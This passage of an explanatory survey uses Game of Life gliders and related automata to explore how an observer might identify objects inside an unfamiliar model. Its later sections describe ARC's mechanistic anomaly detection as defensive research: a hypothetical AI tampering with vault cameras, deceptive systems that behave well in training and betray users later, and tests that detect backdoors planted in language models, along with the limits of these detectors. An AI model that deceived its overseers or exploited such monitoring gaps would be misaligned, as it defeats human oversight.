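flow = (1 − α) × (slope of attractiveness) − α × (slope of mass)

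The number α rises from 0 to 1 as a place becomes crowded, so the second term pushes matter out of dense areas. At each step, the program moves every cell's mass along the flow, spreads it over a small square, and divides it among the cells the square overlaps, so the total mass stays the same.

Plantec and colleagues ran Lenia and Flow-Lenia with the same 105 random sets of parameters. Lenia mostly produced empty grids or patterns that spread everywhere, while Flow-Lenia mostly produced compact patterns. They also tried to train creatures to move in one direction as fast as possible. In Lenia, every trained pattern exploded. In Flow-Lenia, simple evolutionary search found creatures that moved fast, got past obstacles or followed a chemical trail.

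Conservation also lets an observer trace matter over time. The program calculates what share of each cell's mass moves to every nearby cell. By combining these shares over many steps, an observer could work out how much of a creature's matter came from any earlier creature. This calculation is impossible in Life because live cells appear and disappear.

Plantec and colleagues tracked creatures by the parameters of their rules instead. They attached some of these parameters to the matter, so that creatures with different rules could live on the same grid. When matter with different parameters arrives in the same cell, the program picks one set at random, favouring larger arrivals, and all the matter in the cell adopts it. A creature can therefore grow by converting the matter of another. Tracking by matter and tracking by parameters then give different answers, because the converted matter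 came from one creature but has the parameters of the other.

Neither tracking parameters nor tracking mass is enough to define an individual. Plantec and colleagues counted every distinct set of parameters as a species, however small the difference, but they often saw stable structures that looked like a single creature and contained several sets. They suggest using information measures, such as those of Krakauer and colleagues, to define individuals better. Creatures can also divide or merge while mass is conserved. If a creature splits in half, an observer can account for all its mass and still not know which half, if either, is the original.

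### Critters and the case for reversible rules

Altair proposed a different change, to reversible rules, in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*. A rule is reversible if every grid has exactly one possible predecessor. Life is not reversible, because an empty grid could have been empty or contained a single live cell one step earlier. Altair thinks most of the ways Life differs from physics, including its vanishing objects and destructive collisions, are related to its irreversibility. Our universe seems to follow a reversible law, at least to a very good approximation, so Altair expects results from reversible automata to be more relevant to it.

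dmishin (2013), in *Reversible Cellular Automata*, explains that no algorithm can decide for every two-dimensional rule whether it is reversible. Designers get around this by dividing the grid into blocks and changing each block separately. If different blocks always give different results, the step can be undone. The division then shifts before the next step, so that influences can pass from one block to another.

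Critters, which Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus described in 1987, works like this with two-by-two blocks. The result depends on how many cells in the block are live:

```
before   . .    # .    # #    # #    # #
         . .    . .    . .    # .    # #

after    # #    . #    # #    # .    . .
         # #    # #    . .    . .    . .
```

A block with two live cells stays the same, while every cell in any other block switches between live and dead. A block with three live cells also rotates 180 degrees. Each of the 16 possible blocks produces a different result.

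Empty blocks become full and full blocks become empty, so the background alternates between all dead and all live. A program that looks for live cells would find one enormous object every other step. A program that first learns the background, as in Rupe and Crutchfield's method, should avoid this problem. The number of cells that differ from the background never changes.

This conservation law and reversibility together limit what a collision can do, as Margolus argues in *Crystalline Computation* (1999). Suppose two gliders collide on an otherwise empty grid and form a tangle that nothing ever leaves. A tangle confined to a fixed region has a finite number of possible states, so it must repeat one and enter a loop. But a reversible run cannot enter a loop from outside, because the state where it entered would have two predecessors, one on the loop and one off it. Something must therefore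 leave the tangle. The two gliders have eight cells between them, and the only moving objects that eight cells can form are one or two gliders, so at least one glider must come out.

The argument needs both reversibility and conservation, because reversibility only proves that something leaves, and with conservation alone the eight cells could stay behind as debris. Altair uses reversibility to show that some live cells must eventually escape from any collision between spaceships. Gliders themselves are not always conserved, since two can go in and only one come out. One commenter therefore overstated the result in calling reversible automata a good source of provable large-scale facts such as "conservation of gliders".

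The argument also doesn't establish the identity of the glider that comes out. *Any serious survey of constructions in Margolus Critters?*, a thread on a forum for Life enthusiasts, describes a glider that hits a small checkerboard, turns by 90 degrees and leaves the checkerboard shifted diagonally. It is natural to say that both objects survived. In another example, two gliders meet head-on and two leave at right angles to the original paths, but there is no obvious way to match the gliders that leave with those that arrived. An observer could recover the whole history by running the rule backwards, but would need the state of every cell on the grid, including any debris, and not just the outgoing glider.

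Reversible rules also need different starting conditions to produce objects. Margolus (1984) points out in *Physics-like models of computation* that a grid filled with random cells keeps looking random under a reversible rule. Such a rule never turns two different grids into the same one, so it cannot map the random-looking grids, which are almost all possible grids, to the much smaller number that look orderly. Critters therefore has no equivalent of ash. A census that starts from completely random grids would find no objects, but gliders escape from a random patch placed in a large empty area.

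Reversible rules can produce many different spaceships from such starts. *The Single Rotation rule* (dmishin, 2013) studies a rule that rotates a block by 90 degrees if exactly one of its cells is live and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Random activity produced 90 different spaceships, compared with two in Life by dmishin's count. Larger spaceships also appear occasionally in Life, but the difference is still great. A person would struggle to learn all 90 by sight, so this rule would be a better test than Life for a method meant to work without a catalogue.

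### Objections to the physical analogy

Readers of Altair's post asked why alignment researchers should want an automaton to resemble physics. Altair was mainly interested in optimization. A reversible automaton on a finite board must eventually return to its starting state, and it visits every state on its loop equally often. Altair concluded that long-term optimization is impossible there, which makes such a board a clear starting point for studying other cases. A commenter objected that an optimizer may be able to choose the starting state, and therefore the loop. The loops can also be extremely long, so the eventual return may not matter to anything that happens on the board.

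Another objection was that reversibility leaves out a more important feature of physical objects. A ball can be at rest or move at almost any speed and still be the same ball. Physical laws allow this because they have a symmetry, relativity, under which adding a velocity to everything in a possible history gives another possible history. Automata such as Life and Critters have no such symmetry. A Life glider always travels at c/4, and a block can't be set in motion. One commenter argued that velocity doesn't really exist in such a world, and that it's better to think of gliders as crystals in space and time. Others doubted that any automaton on a grid could have the symmetry.

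A third commenter replied that this was too strong. Physicists routinely assign velocities to quasiparticles, disturbances in a material that behave like particles, even in systems without the symmetry. Someone also asked whether a glider really moves, since each cell only affects its neighbours. The reply was that modern physics describes electrons and light in much the same way, as patterns in fields that re-create themselves from place to place.

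The objection about speed matters for recognition because people learn that a moving ball and a resting ball are the same kind of thing partly by seeing one become the other. In Life or Critters, an observer has to learn each moving pattern separately. In Lenia, a creature can travel in any direction, but its speed still depends on its shape and the rule.

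## Pointing to a glider through the reason for a correlation

Most of the methods described so far let the observer look at the whole grid. In 2022 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a way for an observer to find gliders while seeing only two cells and not knowing the rule. The observer notices that the two cells' histories are correlated, trains a model that reproduces the correlation, and then looks inside the model for the reason the cells are correlated. If the reason is that something crossed from one cell to the other, the observer can define "glider" as the thing that crosses.

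The proposal appears in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Finding gliders in the game of life*. It illustrates ARC's approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of finding out what an AI model knows about the world when its outputs do not reveal it. ELK is closely related to ontology identification, since both require finding a familiar thing inside an unfamiliar model.

### Two sensors and a trained model

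Sensors A and B sit on a diagonal, 25 cells apart, and each fires on every step when its own cell is live. A glider takes 100 steps to travel from A to B. Suppose that each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were unrelated, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The observers see this happen on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They call it an A-B pattern and guess that an object is travelling between the sensors. They name the object a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells. Christiano chose these rates for illustration.

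The observers then train a generative model, a program that turns random bits into artificial sensor records resembling the real ones. Christiano supposes that the trained model works by simulating Life. It uses the random bits to fill a large grid with 10% of cells live, runs the grid for 1,000 steps, and outputs the histories of two cells. The observers can inspect every number in this calculation, but none is labeled.

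This is a generous assumption, because a real network might predict the sensors in some messier way. But it guarantees that the glider is somewhere in the model, so the observers' only difficulty is finding it without knowing what it looks like.

### Estimating the rate without running the grid

The observers look for a heuristic argument that A-B patterns should be common. Such an argument is weaker than a proof. It treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to connect them, and anyone who finds a connection can revise the estimate. ARC calls this starting point the presumption of independence. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues with asking in 2022 whether there is a general framework for this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians reason this way informally when they estimate the number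 of twin primes before anyone can prove the answer.

The crudest argument treats all cells as independent. If each cell is live with probability p, a given cell is live at the next step with probability

56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶

The first term is the probability that exactly three of the cell's eight neighbours are live. The second is the probability that the cell is live and has exactly two live neighbours. Starting from 10%, the formula gives about 5% after one step, which is correct because the starting cells are independent. It gives about 0.75% after two steps and almost nothing soon afterwards. These later figures are too low because, after the first step, live cells tend to have live neighbours, and some groups settle into ash that never disappears.

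This argument contains nothing that connects A with B, so it predicts A-B patterns only at the rate of coincidence. ARC improves it by adding a chain of events:

1. The starting grid happens to contain a glider. Each of the four phases has five live cells, so the chance at any given place is 4 × 0.1⁵, or 0.004%.
2. Nothing gets in the glider's way. The crude argument makes this likely, since it predicts an almost empty grid.
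3. The Life rule then carries the glider across A and, 100 steps later, across B.

| | A-B patterns, as a share of steps |
|---|---|
| Independent cells | 0.0001% |
| Gliders present at the start | 0.004% |
| Observed in the example | 0.01% |

The second estimate is 40 times the first and accounts for about 40% of the observed rate. It is rough because it doesn't require the other four cells in the three-by-three box to be dead, which they must be for the five live cells to form a glider. Adding that requirement lowers the chance at each place to about 0.0026%.

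The estimate also treats a chance per place as if it were a rate per step. A glider sets off a sensor if it travels along any of four neighbouring diagonals, and it does so on five steps as it passes. For any one step, 20 combinations of starting place and phase would therefore set off A. Counting all of them gives a rate of 0.02% for the five live cells alone, and 0.013% with the box requirement. If all 17 of the dead cells that Beer counts as part of a glider have to be dead at the start, the rate falls to 0.0033%, which is close to the original figure only by coincidence. None of these rates account for ash or for gliders that form later. Ash matters more as the run goes on, because a glider that reaches A at step 800 has already crossed 200 cells.

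None of this undermines the idea, since the argument only has to identify the main mechanism. But the next stage of the proposal needs an argument that accounts for nearly all of the correlation, and this one does not.

### From an argument to a detector

A person who read the argument could work out that a glider is a particular arrangement of five cells. Christiano wanted a procedure that works even if nobody reads the argument, because an explanation of a network with trillions of parameters may be too long for anyone to follow. The procedure checks whether the steps of the argument held for a new A-B pattern. If the five cells were there at the start and the path was clear, a glider produced the pattern. Otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or came from another mechanism.

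The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a companion post, turns this into a general method. Let f(x) be a feature of a model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts an A-B pattern. The observers explain why f varies as it does over a trusted set of training cases. For a new input x*, they ask how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f comes from the same reasons. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way.

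A realistic explanation would include several reasons for the same pattern. ARC's example has three:

| Reason for an A-B pattern | Rate |
|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% |
| A and B fire by coincidence | 0.0001% |
| An acorn appears between them | 0.000001% |

The acorn is a seven-cell pattern that grows for thousands of steps, and its debris might set off both sensors at the right times. ARC was not sure that it could, but used it as a simple stand-in for a rare mechanism. If the procedure accepted a case whenever any of the three reasons held, it would count acorns and coincidences as gliders. Coincidences are easy to exclude, because they add nothing to the correlation. To exclude acorns, the observers choose a small tolerance ε, such as 0.1%. Suppose the reasons are separate and have probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

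sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

For each new case, the procedure finds the plausibly good set that explains the case least, and flags the case if that set fails to explain it. Acorns provide only about 0.025% of the correlation, so gliders alone make a plausibly good set. That set does not explain a pattern caused by an acorn, so the procedure flags the pattern. Every plausibly good set includes gliders, so an ordinary glider passes.

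ARC had earlier hoped to exclude acorns by choosing the simplest argument that explained most of the correlation, but came to think this would not always work. The newer rule is more cautious, but it can raise false alarms. If a billion equally common mechanisms contribute to a pattern and ε is one in a billion, the procedure can drop any one of them, so it flags every case.

### Glider guns and the latest common cause

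Suppose that a glider gun forms by chance and fires a stream of gliders across both sensors. A glider causes every A-B pattern, but the method probably flags them all, because the argument from the training cases includes the glider's origin in a random arrangement of starting cells, and these gliders came from a gun. ARC describes the result as an anomaly detector rather than the glider detector the observers wanted.

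They could add examples of guns to the training set if they had any. But in the situations that worry ARC, they might not be able to label them. Guns might appear only in worlds that also contain an AI capable of tampering with the sensors.

Christiano's suggested remedy uses the two sensors to triangulate. Many earlier events contribute to both firings, but the latest one they share is the arrival of the glider at A. The procedure therefore considers only explanations that account for three things at once:

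- the correlation between A and B in the training cases
- the fact that A fired in the new case
- the fact that B fired in the new case.

It flags the case if one of these explanations fails to account for the connection between the two firings.

When a glider gun produces the gliders, an explanation of the training correlation must include the step "a glider that crosses A and meets no debris reaches B 100 steps later". An explanation of why B fired this time must include the fact that a glider crossed A and met no debris. Together these imply the A-B pattern, so no explanation can leave the connection out. If one glider hit A and a different one hit B, an explanation can account for each firing separately, so the procedure flags the case.

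If this worked, it would also let an observer refer to one glider in a stream of identical ones, which several earlier methods could not do. Gliders from Gosper's gun are thirty steps apart, and each finishes crossing a sensor within eight steps, so a lag of exactly 100 steps always pairs a firing of A with a firing of B by the same glider. The observer could then refer to the third glider as the one that caused a particular firing.

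ARC did not know whether this idea would work. Correlation is a property of many cases, and it is unclear what it means to explain the correlation in a single case. Christiano thought this could make sense for cumulant propagation, a method that carries averages, covariances and higher-order statistics through a calculation one step at a time. According to the companion post, ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

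### Damaged gliders

ARC also listed the verdicts it would expect if the whole scheme worked:

| What happens | Is it a glider? |
|---|---|
| One glider crosses A and another crosses B | No |
| A glider crosses A and hits debris, and a new glider forms nearby and heads for B | No |
| A glider hits debris and starts to fall apart, then hits more debris and recovers | Probably not |
| A gun made the glider | Hopefully yes |
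| Machinery clears debris out of the glider's path | Hopefully yes |

The third verdict depends on how often such rescues happen. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1%. If rescued gliders cause one in 5,000 of the A-B patterns in training, the procedure can leave rescues out of the explanation, and it flags them. If they cause one in 500, the explanation has to include rescues, and a rescued glider counts. The frequency of rescues doesn't matter under Steinhart's definition, where any damage ends the glider, or under Doubrovinski's test of causal descent. It is odd for one glider's identity to depend on what happened to others, but the observers are trying to capture their own concept, which they formed from the cases they had seen.

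The proposal helps less with the remaining test cases. Empty space is not a problem, because sensors that never fire have no correlation to explain. The two-sensor setting does not cover touching still lifes, and the method does not draw a boundary around anything. In ARC's argument, the dead cells near the glider matter only as part of the condition that nothing blocks its path.

### Splitting an argument into special cases

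A more technical difficulty could make the detector flag everything. Take a new case with an ordinary glider, and pick four live cells in its starting grid that are far from the glider's path. The chance that those particular four cells are all live is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Now divide the original argument in two:

- Those four cells are all live, and a glider travels from A to B.
- Those four cells are not all live, and a glider travels from A to B.

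The second part explains 99.99% of the training correlation, which is above the threshold, but it does not cover the new case, so the procedure flags that case. An observer can find four such cells in almost any starting grid, so no glider would pass.

ARC hoped the structure of the arguments would exclude such divisions. The reasoning about the glider never uses the four cells, so one might say that the second part still covers a case in which all four are live. Alternatively, the observers could fix one argument at the start and consider only its subsets, none of which would mention the four cells if the full argument didn't.

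Neither repair clearly deals with relevant conditions. A glider's starting place affects whether it reaches A, so it belongs in the argument. In a run of 1,000 steps, a glider could start from about 3,600 combinations of place and phase and cross both sensors. If all were equally likely to succeed, each would provide about 0.03% of the correlation. A procedure that treated them as separate reasons could drop any one and flag the normal glider that started there. The companion post covers the general danger by saying that choosing a subset should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can select cases at will. Triangulation would help here too, since it ignores where the glider came from.

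### Strawberries, diamonds and replicas

Life was a stand-in for physics, and ARC argued that the same method could find a strawberry inside a model of quantum fields. The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who uses the task of putting a strawberry on a plate to show how hard it is to direct a very capable AI. The observers begin with a set of properties that tend to occur together, such as the shape, the red colour, the green stem, the seeds and the flavour. A new object counts as a strawberry if every argument that explains 99.9999% of this correlation also explains it in the new case.

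By this test, a strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count. The test should exclude a laboratory imitation, a fruit grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome, and a strawberry that someone smashed and carefully rebuilt. Even an exact atomic replica fails, since its colour and flavour go together because a machine copied both, whereas in the training cases they go together because of the plant's ancestry and growth.

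Christiano at first thought rejecting the replica was a bug, then decided it was "exactly the right behavior". He compared it with asking an AI to move a person from one place to another, where it should not be acceptable to kill the person and create a perfect copy at the destination.

Rejecting the replica strawberry is consistent with the hope that a glider from a gun should count, because the two cases start from different observations. Sensors A and B respond to the same five cells, so the latest common cause is the glider itself, whatever made it. A strawberry's colour and flavour come from different molecules, which are normally connected further back, by the plant's genes. If the observers relied instead on two cameras that both detected the red pigment, they would have to accept the replica, because the pigment would be the latest common cause. The method therefore finds the cause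 of whichever correlation the observers started with, rather than a single concept of a strawberry in the model.

Rejecting replicas makes more sense for ARC's intended use, detecting fakes. In the standard ELK example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while cameras watch. The cameras normally show the diamond from one moment to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. That reason no longer holds if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, even though the picture stays the same, or if someone tampers with the cameras. ARC hoped the method would similarly catch deceptive AI systems that behaved well in training for one reason and badly afterwards for another.

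### New behaviour that is harmless

An AI might also protect the diamond with a clever defence that never occurred in training. The cameras would then show a diamond for an unusual reason, even though nothing was wrong. Vaniver, commenting on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), thought that the important cases are typically ones where we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, developed this objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). He imagines a robber sending a swarm of nanobots, and an AI shooting them down with nanobots of its own. It is hard to see how a detector could treat this as the usual way of keeping a diamond safe but treat camera tampering as an anomaly. Matolcsi's colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, whereas he feared them whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He admitted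 that the disagreement was hard to pin down because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm. ARC recommended the critique to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025).

By then ARC had another proposal, based on the idea that tampering is fragile. An observer works out what would have happened if the AI had taken only half of its actions. If the AI was hacking two cameras, one may then show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If it was honestly defending the diamond, the robber may succeed, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi found this clever but pointed out that it fails if the robber tampers with the cameras. An honest AI would then be defending the cameras as well as the diamond, and if half of its actions were removed, the cameras would disagree.

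He also doubted that the method would catch a deceptive AI. Such a system might behave well in training and later betray its users for the same reason, which is that each helps it gain power.

### Tests on neural networks

Experiments on real networks have tested whether detectors simpler than heuristic arguments can tell normal from abnormal processing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt named one kind of character ("Alice") and to use a faulty shortcut when it named another ("Bob"). They fitted detectors to each model's internal activity on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of character apart on hard questions with unfamiliar names.

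The scores are the probability that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were perfect on addition, but none worked on every task with both models. Some failures on other tasks happened because Llama had not really learned the two ways of answering. Llama had learned both ways for populations and sentiment, so this does not explain the results on those tasks.

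An earlier version of the data used a single name for each character, and detectors could score well by relying on the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, scores on most tasks fell. A detector that responds to a new name flags something unusual about the input but not about the reasoning, and ARC's method is supposed to distinguish the two.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, came closer to asking whether the usual reason covers a new case. Their program makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how much each change disturbs the network's answers. If the network handles a new input with the same mechanisms it uses for a set of trusted examples, the disturbances for that input should rise and fall with those for the examples. For instance, the disturbances for a picture that the network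 recognises as an aeroplane by its wings should correlate with those for trusted aeroplane pictures, unlike those for a picture it labels an aeroplane because of a hidden checkerboard mark.

They tested this on backdoors, which are secret triggers trained into a network. On a standard set of image backdoors, the method scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 is perfect. The best rival scored 0.83. When the trigger had been in only 0.1% of the training images, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. In language models, the method scored at least 0.98 in every test, on the same measure as in the table above. The best rival scored 0.91 on one of these models, which had been trained to make its internal activity look normal when the backdoor was active.

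These are strong results on triggers that researchers planted, but they don't solve the glider gun problem and may even illustrate it. The same method separated ordinary photographs of house numbers from the animals and vehicles that the network had learned to classify. Keenan and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that it detects many kinds of anomaly. But house numbers are harmless, so someone who wanted to detect only sabotage would count them as false alarms. The method also needs a set of trusted examples in which both the answers and the mechanisms behind them are normal.

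ARC had proposed a test in Life itself, which neither study used. It has a 100-by-100 grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), and an agent that can send in gliders from the edge. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has crossed both. The detector would then have to recognise cases in which two separate gliders happened to arrive at the right times. Christiano expected that simply training a classifier would solve this, but that solving it through explanations would be much harder.

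### What ARC works on instead

Michael Winer of ARC listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the organisation's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). In his own view, nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was "mostly on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well at all.

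Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives a similar account in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He still believes that explanations will help people define goals in terms of the causes of regularities. But ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

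ARC now concentrates on the first half of the glider proposal, estimating how often something happens by analysing a computation instead of running it many times. Measuring the rate of A-B patterns to within about 10% by sampling would take roughly a million independent steps. The argument about five live cells gives a rough figure without running the grid. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that, given a suitable explanation of the computation's structure, some analysis of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. In the time needed for 1/ε² random samples, the analysis should produce an estimate whose average squared error is no more than ε² times the variance of the output. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

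The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning it cannot assume that unexamined inputs resemble the examined ones. Suppose a program has 2ⁿ possible inputs, the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and the first hundred inputs tried all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ until it had a structural reason to expect 1 on other inputs. This matters for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tries.

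The clearest success so far is with simple layered networks that have random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate such a network's average output without running it. For a network with n units per layer, the method is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. But the method relies on the weights being random. Training creates particular high-order correlations, and ARC cannot yet track the ones that matter. Anything like a glider in a trained model would presumably be found in those correlations.

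ARC also tried to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a purely mathematical test. It conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better than sampling, by a small margin. If so, researchers could simply search for estimators that beat sampling by that margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which ARC checked with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling, but "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Hilton and colleagues called the roughly one person-year of work on the conjecture a strategic mistake, because AI systems were likely to be able to settle such a formal problem soon. They have since put more of their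 effort into conceptual work.

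## Whether different observers must arrive at the same objects

ARC's method looks for one group's concept inside another system's model. This search would be much easier if every capable observer of the same world had to form roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he divided it into three claims. The first is that many different kinds of mind will converge on similar abstractions. The second is that those abstractions are mostly the ones people already use. The third is that they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance, since very few details of a small region affect anything far away.

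Wentworth's everyday example is a water bottle. It contains more than 10²³ particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. In a short summary of the hypothesis, he adds that science could not work as it does unless such compact descriptions were common. He also notes that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are an enormous number of ways to sort all possible pictures into apples and everything else. He infers that the baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts, and that adults must have much the same list.

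### What gets out of a patch of Life

Wentworth's main early result, the telephone theorem, is about worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. If we draw a series of nested boundaries around a region, any information about the region must cross every boundary to reach distant parts of the world, like a message in the game of telephone. Some information may be lost at each boundary, and lost information can't be recovered, so the amount that gets through eventually levels off. Very far out, the only information left is what passes almost perfectly from each boundary to the next.

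For example, suppose one of the census's random 16-by-16 squares in Life is alone on an empty grid. Its starting contents take 256 bits to record. Once the square has settled, it can affect distant cells only through the spaceships it released, nearly all of which are gliders. A distant observer needs roughly 20 bits per glider to record its direction, path and departure time. The blocks and blinkers left behind don't affect distant cells unless something runs into them.

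### Two conditions and a guarantee

The telephone theorem describes what happens in the limit of infinite distance. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a result that needs only two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each observer's model may include latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that help explain the observations. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

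Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once an observer knows Λ. Redundancy means that an observer can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. An observer can measure it from either chunk, and once they know it, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing more about the other.

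The theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. If both latents satisfy mediation and Alice's is also redundant, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. For example, Alice could be a Life player and Bob an alien whose model has nothing labelled "glider". If the glider is a natural latent over two parts of the grid, and Bob's variables explain why those parts are correlated, then Bob's variables must determine whether a glider was there.

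The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must still be equal because both equal Alice's latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows just one value of Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary for Alice to get this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because an observer who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. To be guaranteed a function of Bob's latent in either case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

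Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Let H(Λ | X) be the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after an observer sees X. Then

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's latent is known, and ε_red is the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of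 uncertainty about that majority.

### The glider on its path

The paper has no example from an automaton, but a glider's path is easy to test. The test uses two five-by-five patches, the second 25 cells down and 25 cells to the right of the first. X₁ is the contents of the first patch at some step, and X₂ is the contents of the second 100 steps later. Λ specifies whether a glider crossed from the middle of the first patch to the middle of the second, and in which of its four phases.

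Redundancy roughly holds. An observer who sees a glider heading the right way in the first patch can expect it to reach the second in the same phase, because gliders repeat their shape every four generations and 100 is a multiple of four. An observer who sees a glider in the second patch can infer that it was in the first. Both inferences can fail, since debris may destroy a glider before it reaches the second patch, and a glider seen there may have formed along the way.

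Mediation roughly holds too. If a glider crossed in a known phase, the observer knows all 25 cells of both patches, so neither patch adds information about the other. If no glider crossed, the patches mostly contain empty space or unrelated ash, which are nearly independent at that distance. Exceptions occur at the edges. A glider travelling one diagonal over puts the same off-centre shape in both patches, so a complete latent must also record its position. If only a corner of the glider is inside the patch, the observer sees a single live cell and cannot tell what it belongs to. Larger patches make this rarer.

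Λ must include the glider's phase. If it recorded only that a glider had crossed, the phase in the first patch would still predict the phase in the second, so the patches would share two bits that Λ leaves out, assuming all four phases were equally likely. The natural latent is therefore more specific than the word "glider". The guarantee still covers the ordinary word, because the proof requires only that Alice's latent be redundant, and either patch alone is enough to tell whether a glider crossed.

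Single cells do much worse. In the two-sensor example from the Alignment Research Center, A fires on 0.1% of steps, but B follows exactly 100 steps later only a tenth of the time. The glider explains almost all of the correlation between them, so it nearly satisfies mediation, but it falls short on redundancy because a live cell at A could belong to ash or to a glider going somewhere else. For comparison, suppose that nine in ten gliders seen in the first patch complete the crossing, and that crossings occur on 0.01% of steps in both cases. Before looking, an observer has about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether a glider is crossing.

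| What the observer checks at A | Chance of a crossing if it is there | Average uncertainty left (bits) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One live cell | 10% | 0.00047 | 32% |
| A whole glider | 90% | 0.00005 | 3.5% |

If the observation at B is equally informative, the theorem allows another observer's latent to leave up to twice as much uncertainty, or about 64% for single cells and 7% for whole patches, so the guarantee is weak for single cells and strong for patches. The errors are meaningful only relative to the information at stake, since 0.00047 bits looks negligible only because crossings are rare. Judged by absolute error, a constant would be about as good a natural latent for the two sensors as the glider, even though it tells the observer nothing. A constant is perfectly redundant, and ignoring the correlation between A and B adds an error of only about 0.0005 bits.

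In a draft from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, in which an observer must be able to recover the same information about Λ with any one part missing. By that standard, "a glider is here" is approximately a natural latent over the individual cells of a single patch, since hiding one cell rarely stops anyone recognising the glider. But with the weaker condition, the theorem needed an extra assumption that the two observers' latents were related only through the observations, and a latent could contain irrelevant random noise and still count as natural.

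### Streams, ash and damaged gliders

A stream of gliders from a gun gives a different result from a lone glider. Suppose the observer knows that a gun fires every thirty steps but not when it started, and watches each patch for thirty steps, so that a glider always passes. Either patch reveals the timing, and the timing determines everything else in both, so the natural latent is the timing of the whole stream. It can't be used to refer to an individual glider, such as the third. If somebody deletes gliders at random, each glider's presence becomes a separate piece of information, shared only by patches on that glider's course. Whether the stream is one thing or many therefore depends on the assumed distribution of runs, as it did for measures of individuality.

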